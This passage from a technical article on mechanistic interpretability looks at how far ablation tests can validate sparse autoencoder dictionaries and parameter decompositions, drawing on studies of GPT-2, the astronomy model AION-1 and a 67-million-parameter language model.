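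A re-audit in the same paper, with retrained SAEs, gives a better estimate. In the degraded SAE, 18 features passed the test, but 3 of them were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed, but 2 were inert, both with a cosine above 0.999.

In all five inert cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned a single entry for that axis. The matching procedure ignored the sign of the cosine, so the entry counted as a match for both features, although it could fire for only one. When the audit forced one such entry to a negative value, the output for the other feature rose 310 times as much as the remaining outputs moved on average. The SAE had found the right axis but had not separated the two features on it. Ablating the entry therefore gave a false negative for the feature it could not fire for, whereas projecting out the axis would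 have affected both features.

The audit then applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. Only 7 concepts had a matching feature, even at a lowered threshold of 0.5 cosine similarity, and 1 of those 7 features was inert. One SAE feature was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean the dictionary has too few separate features, or it could result from estimating each concept's direction from a handful of prompts.

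### Fifteen dictionaries for one task

In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared SAEs with simpler ways of finding a direction. The model, AION-1, estimates galaxies' properties from images and other survey data, including a map that marks where the survey detected an object. Moving the mark by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 percent.

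Kendiukhov tried to undo this error by adding a direction to the model's state halfway through the encoder. This tests whether the direction is sufficient to restore the estimate, not whether it's necessary, but it raises the same question about what a successful intervention shows about a dictionary.

One candidate direction was the difference between the average state with a correct map and the average state with a misplaced one. Kendiukhov also trained 15 SAEs, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and 16 to 64 active at a time, and built a direction from each SAE's most relevant features. All the directions had the same length.

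| Direction added | Share of the error undone |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| From the 15 SAEs | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference of averages | 64.3% |
| From principal component analysis | 68.1–73.4% |

All 15 SAEs beat the random direction, but only two beat the difference of averages, and only one beat principal component analysis. Three SAEs with 2,048 features, 32 active at a time, differed only in their random seed and scored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent. This 18.4-point spread is wider than the gap between the median SAE and the difference of averages, so a test of one SAE could have suggested either that SAEs generally beat the difference of averages or that they don't.

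Reconstruction error was not a reliable way to pick out the useful SAEs. The SAE with the lowest error undid 53.5 percent of the damage. The SAE that undid the most damage had above-average error, and only about a tenth of its features were ever active.

The difference of averages had some advantage, because it came from the same contrast that the test was meant to reverse. But Kendiukhov also used that contrast to choose the SAE features. If a random direction had been the only control, all of these dictionaries would have looked successful.

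### Building ablation into training

Parameter decomposition uses ablation to find the parts in the first place, instead of testing a finished dictionary. It also splits the model's weights, not its states. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each part $u_c v_c^\top$ reads the input along the direction $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. The parts and the remainder $\Delta$ sum to the original matrix, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

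A second network predicts how important each part is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with altered weights,

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \leq m_c \leq 1, \qquad 0 \leq m_\Delta \leq 1.$$

A part with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training lowers the importances as far as possible while keeping the altered model's predictions close to the original model's in KL divergence.

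It might seem enough to remove all the unimportant parts together and check that the output stays the same. But a false decomposition can pass that test. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1, so that it returns its input, and the only inputs are 1 and 2. Someone splits the weight into three parts:

- A has a weight of 1 and is marked important only for the input 1.
- B has a weight of 1 and is marked important only for the input 2.
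- C has a weight of −1 and is marked unimportant for both.

The weights add up to 1, as they should. For either input, removing all the unimportant parts leaves a single weight of 1 and the right output. But if the input is 1 and we remove only C, A and B double the output. Keeping B changes the output, so B can't be irrelevant to that input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme version, a lookup table with a separate invented part for every training example.

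The stronger requirement is that the output stays the same no matter which subset of the unimportant parts we remove. But $n$ parts have $2^n$ subsets, far too many to test. Random masks approximate the requirement by giving each part a random strength within its permitted range. Adversarial masks use gradient ascent to search for the combination of strengths that changes the output most.

Random masks aren't enough, because the effects of the parts they remove can mostly cancel. Suppose a model has 100 supposedly unimportant parts, of which 50 raise a logit by 0.1 each and 50 lower it by 0.1 each. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, and removing each by a random amount typically moves it by about 0.3. But an adversary can choose to remove just the 50 parts that raise the logit, which lowers it by 5.

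Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. An average of 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token.

| Treatment of the parts, without the remainder | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
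| Random strengths within the permitted range | 2.84 |
| All parts with zero importance removed | 2.94 |

Removing all the unimportant parts together did more damage than the random masks, because the masks left many of those parts partly in place. Joint removal is a weaker test only in that it checks one combination.

The decomposition failed the strictest version of the test. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore wrecks the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't think it should be complete, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would almost never matter together. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to make. That is reasonable for editing a model,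 but it leaves open how strict the test should be when it is used as evidence that the decomposition is right.

The subset requirement seems to discourage needless splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they used for comparison, which are sparse models of what a layer computes, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. However, the stable count doesn't show that each run found the same parts.

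The requirement does much less to prevent parts from being too large. If two parts pass the subset test, the result of merging them will also pass, because there are fewer subsets to check. If all the parts are merged, the whole model is a single part that is always important, and there is nothing to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how complex each part can be and add a penalty for being important too often. They acknowledge that these choices may not be the best. Some of their parts still seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the reading along $v_c$ was positive and the other when it was negative, much like the SAE entries that matched two opposite features.

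### The right units or the right region?

Beating a control usually shows that the region matters, not that the units within it are right. In the astronomy study, 15 dictionaries beat a random direction, though even SAEs with identical settings gave quite different results. In the editing study, directions tied to random starting points did as well as fully trained ones. At most one of these dictionaries can have exactly the right units, so a test they all pass can't identify it.

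A better control would keep the same region but divide it into different units. Removing one direction at a time could provide evidence that "French" and "formal" are better units than blends of them. Deleting the whole plane couldn't, because both pairs of directions span it. Suppose French is the first coordinate, formality is the second, and the blends lie along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. A formal English text has the state $(0, 1)$. Projecting out the French direction doesn't change this state, but projecting out the first blend changes it to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. If the model uses the two properties separately, removing the French direction should harm predictions only on French text, while removing a blend should harm predictions on both French text and formal text.

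A result like that would be evidence for the first pair of units over the second, but only if good units matter on few inputs and do one thing each. An ablation test can't establish that assumption by itself. It also compares only the two decompositions the researcher thought to test.

A score for this kind of selectivity can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark that removes the features most useful to a probe and measures how probe accuracy changes. On artificial data, it ranked a dictionary containing only a quarter of the true features, but with exactly the right directions and strengths, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A high score on an ablation benchmark therefore can't show that a decomposition is right unless the benchmark also gives high scores to known correct decompositions.
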